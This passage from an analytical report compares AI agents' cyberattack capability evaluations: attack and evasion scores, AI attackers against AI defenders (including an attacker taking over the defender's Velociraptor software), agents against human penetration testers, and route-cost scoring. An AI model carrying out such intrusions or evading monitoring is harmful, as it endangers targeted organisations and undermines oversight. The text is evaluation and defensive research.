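Irregular's tests suggest that the ability to complete an attack and the ability to hide it can improve separately. In September 2026, Irregular reported results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 narrow challenges of three kinds:

| Kind of challenge | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 100% | 85% |
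| Evasion | 52% | 51% |

Astra never failed a simulated network attack but was hardly better than Sol at evasion. There were only 22 challenges in all, so the evasion figures must come from few tasks, and a real difference between the models could have gone unnoticed.

Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's on a separate set of challenges that use real software and hardware. The comparison assumed the same price per token for both models, so Astra presumably saved money mostly by using fewer tokens. Astra therefore seems to have become more economical without getting better at evasion.

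This is some indirect evidence against treating efficiency as a sign of stealth. The token savings and the evasion scores come from different challenges, and token counts don't show how many actions an agent took. An agent that uses a million tokens to plan one careful command may be less likely to set off an alarm than one that quickly runs twenty. Irregular didn't publish a measure of either model's routes.

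### What happened when AI defenders fought back?

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers against defenders who were active during the attack, in 20 experiments split evenly between a company network and a military one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one specialised in security.

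The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and used the time to make improvements such as changing passwords and tightening firewall rules. It then watched for signs of an attack and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each experiment lasted about six hours, so the attacker had about five and a half.

Attackers compromised the company network in all ten experiments, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. On the military network, all ten experiments ended with the attacker contained or in a stalemate. The hacking group and the defender's model made no difference to this pattern.

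The study can't show whether a more efficient attacker would have done better, because the same model carried out every attack. Its measures included the time until detection and the behaviour that gave the attacker away, but it didn't compare either with the length of the route.

Speed might have mattered. In earlier work cited by Balassone and colleagues, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over a company range and about 48 cumulative hours to take over a military one. If the ranges in the new study are similar, the attacker had enough time for the company range but far too little for the military one, even without a defender. In that case, an agent that could do 48 hours' work in five hours might have succeeded.

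Balassone and colleagues reject that explanation. They argue that longer experiments wouldn't have changed the results, because the attackers on the military network had run out of workable paths and were repeating the same scans. If so, a more efficient agent would have reached the same dead end sooner. Running the attacker on the same network without a defender could show which explanation is right. In earlier work, the group made such comparisons and found that adding AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by 0% to 55%.

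Active defenders also make cost ratios harder to interpret. A defender who changes a password or closes a connection removes an edge from the attack graph. If the evaluator calculates the lowest-cost route from the original graph, an agent forced to take a longer route gets a low score for not using one that was no longer available. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to update the graph throughout the run.

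Defenders can add edges to the attack graph too. In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the software the defender used to manage its machines, and sent commands through it. A reference graph made before anyone installed that software wouldn't have included this step.

### How do agents compare with professionals?

An agent can be less efficient than a person and still cost less. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent system built for the study, came second overall in its better configuration. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester. At those rates, the agent could take more than three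 times as long as a person to do the same work and still be cheaper.

The agents made more false reports than most of the professionals. The two versions of ARTEMIS each submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid for the better version (82%) and six for the other (55%). Eight of the ten professionals had no invalid findings. A company that hires a tester has to spend staff time checking each false report, while an intruder who follows a false lead may take extra actions on the target, each with some chance of detection.

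In this study, noise had no such consequences. One of the university's IT staff watched the network during the agents' runs to look for problems, not to stop the agents from breaking in. The participants also had permission to be on the network. The results therefore don't show whether the agents or the professionals would have been better at staying hidden.

The scoring also had little to do with efficient routes. Lin and colleagues gave points for serious vulnerabilities and for technically difficult ones, deliberately departing from the usual practice of favouring easy targets. An intruder who took the simplest way in would have earned fewer points than one who took a harder way.

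Short runs weren't a sign of skill either. Codex, running GPT-5, finished in under 20 minutes but outscored only two of the professionals. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and Lin and colleagues scored the first ten. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so agents using current models would probably do better.

ARTEMIS shows that an agent can save time without taking fewer actions. It ran an average of nearly three sub-agents at once, and up to eight. If three sub-agents split 12 independent actions that each take ten minutes, they would finish in 40 minutes instead of two hours. Defenders would have less time to respond but just as many chances to notice the attack. Evaluators assessing how dangerous an agent is should therefore report the number of actions and the time taken separately.

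### Which decisions could use a route score?

A route score is most useful for comparing agents that succeed equally often. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeed equally often, but the newer one needs less time and money. On a range with a reference graph, a cost ratio could show how much of such a saving came from choosing better routes. The rest would come from doing each step with less work.

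Route scores can also help forecast what an attack will cost. Suppose each unit of work in the example network takes 5 million tokens, at $2 per million. The cheapest route would then cost $50. The example run, with a whole-run ratio of 5/12 (0.42), would cost $120. If the agent succeeded half the time and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the average would be $240 per success. Better route choices could save at most $70 on the successful run, so its cost could fall below $50 only if tokens became cheaper or each step took less work.

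Defenders could use the agents' routes, more than the scores, to decide what to fix first. If most agents go through the same step, that step is a good place for a stronger barrier or an alarm. Agents repeatedly took over Velociraptor, for example, which suggests that defenders should protect their own management software.

Blocking only the cheapest route may achieve little. In the example network, closing the step from the admin workstation to the database (A-D) raises the minimum cost from 5 to 7, and also closing the step from the backup server (B-D) raises it to 8. The attack is then 60% more expensive, but if prices fell 13-fold a year, that increase would be cancelled in just over two months. The defender gains much more by closing the third route too, or by placing alarms so that an intruder forced onto a longer route is more likely to trigger one.

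A route score can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Neither criterion includes cost or the number of actions, so a model that succeeds after fifty dead ends still meets the definition. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models, although one typically cost more than twice as much as the other.

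A low route score is also not a good reason for a developer to relax a model's safeguards, since a user with enough money or patience may not care if the agent wastes effort.

A route score also cannot predict whether a particular organisation would catch the agent, even if the edge weights include estimates of alarm risk. Whether the agent is caught depends on what the organisation's alarms can detect, how quickly its staff respond and how well the agent hides.
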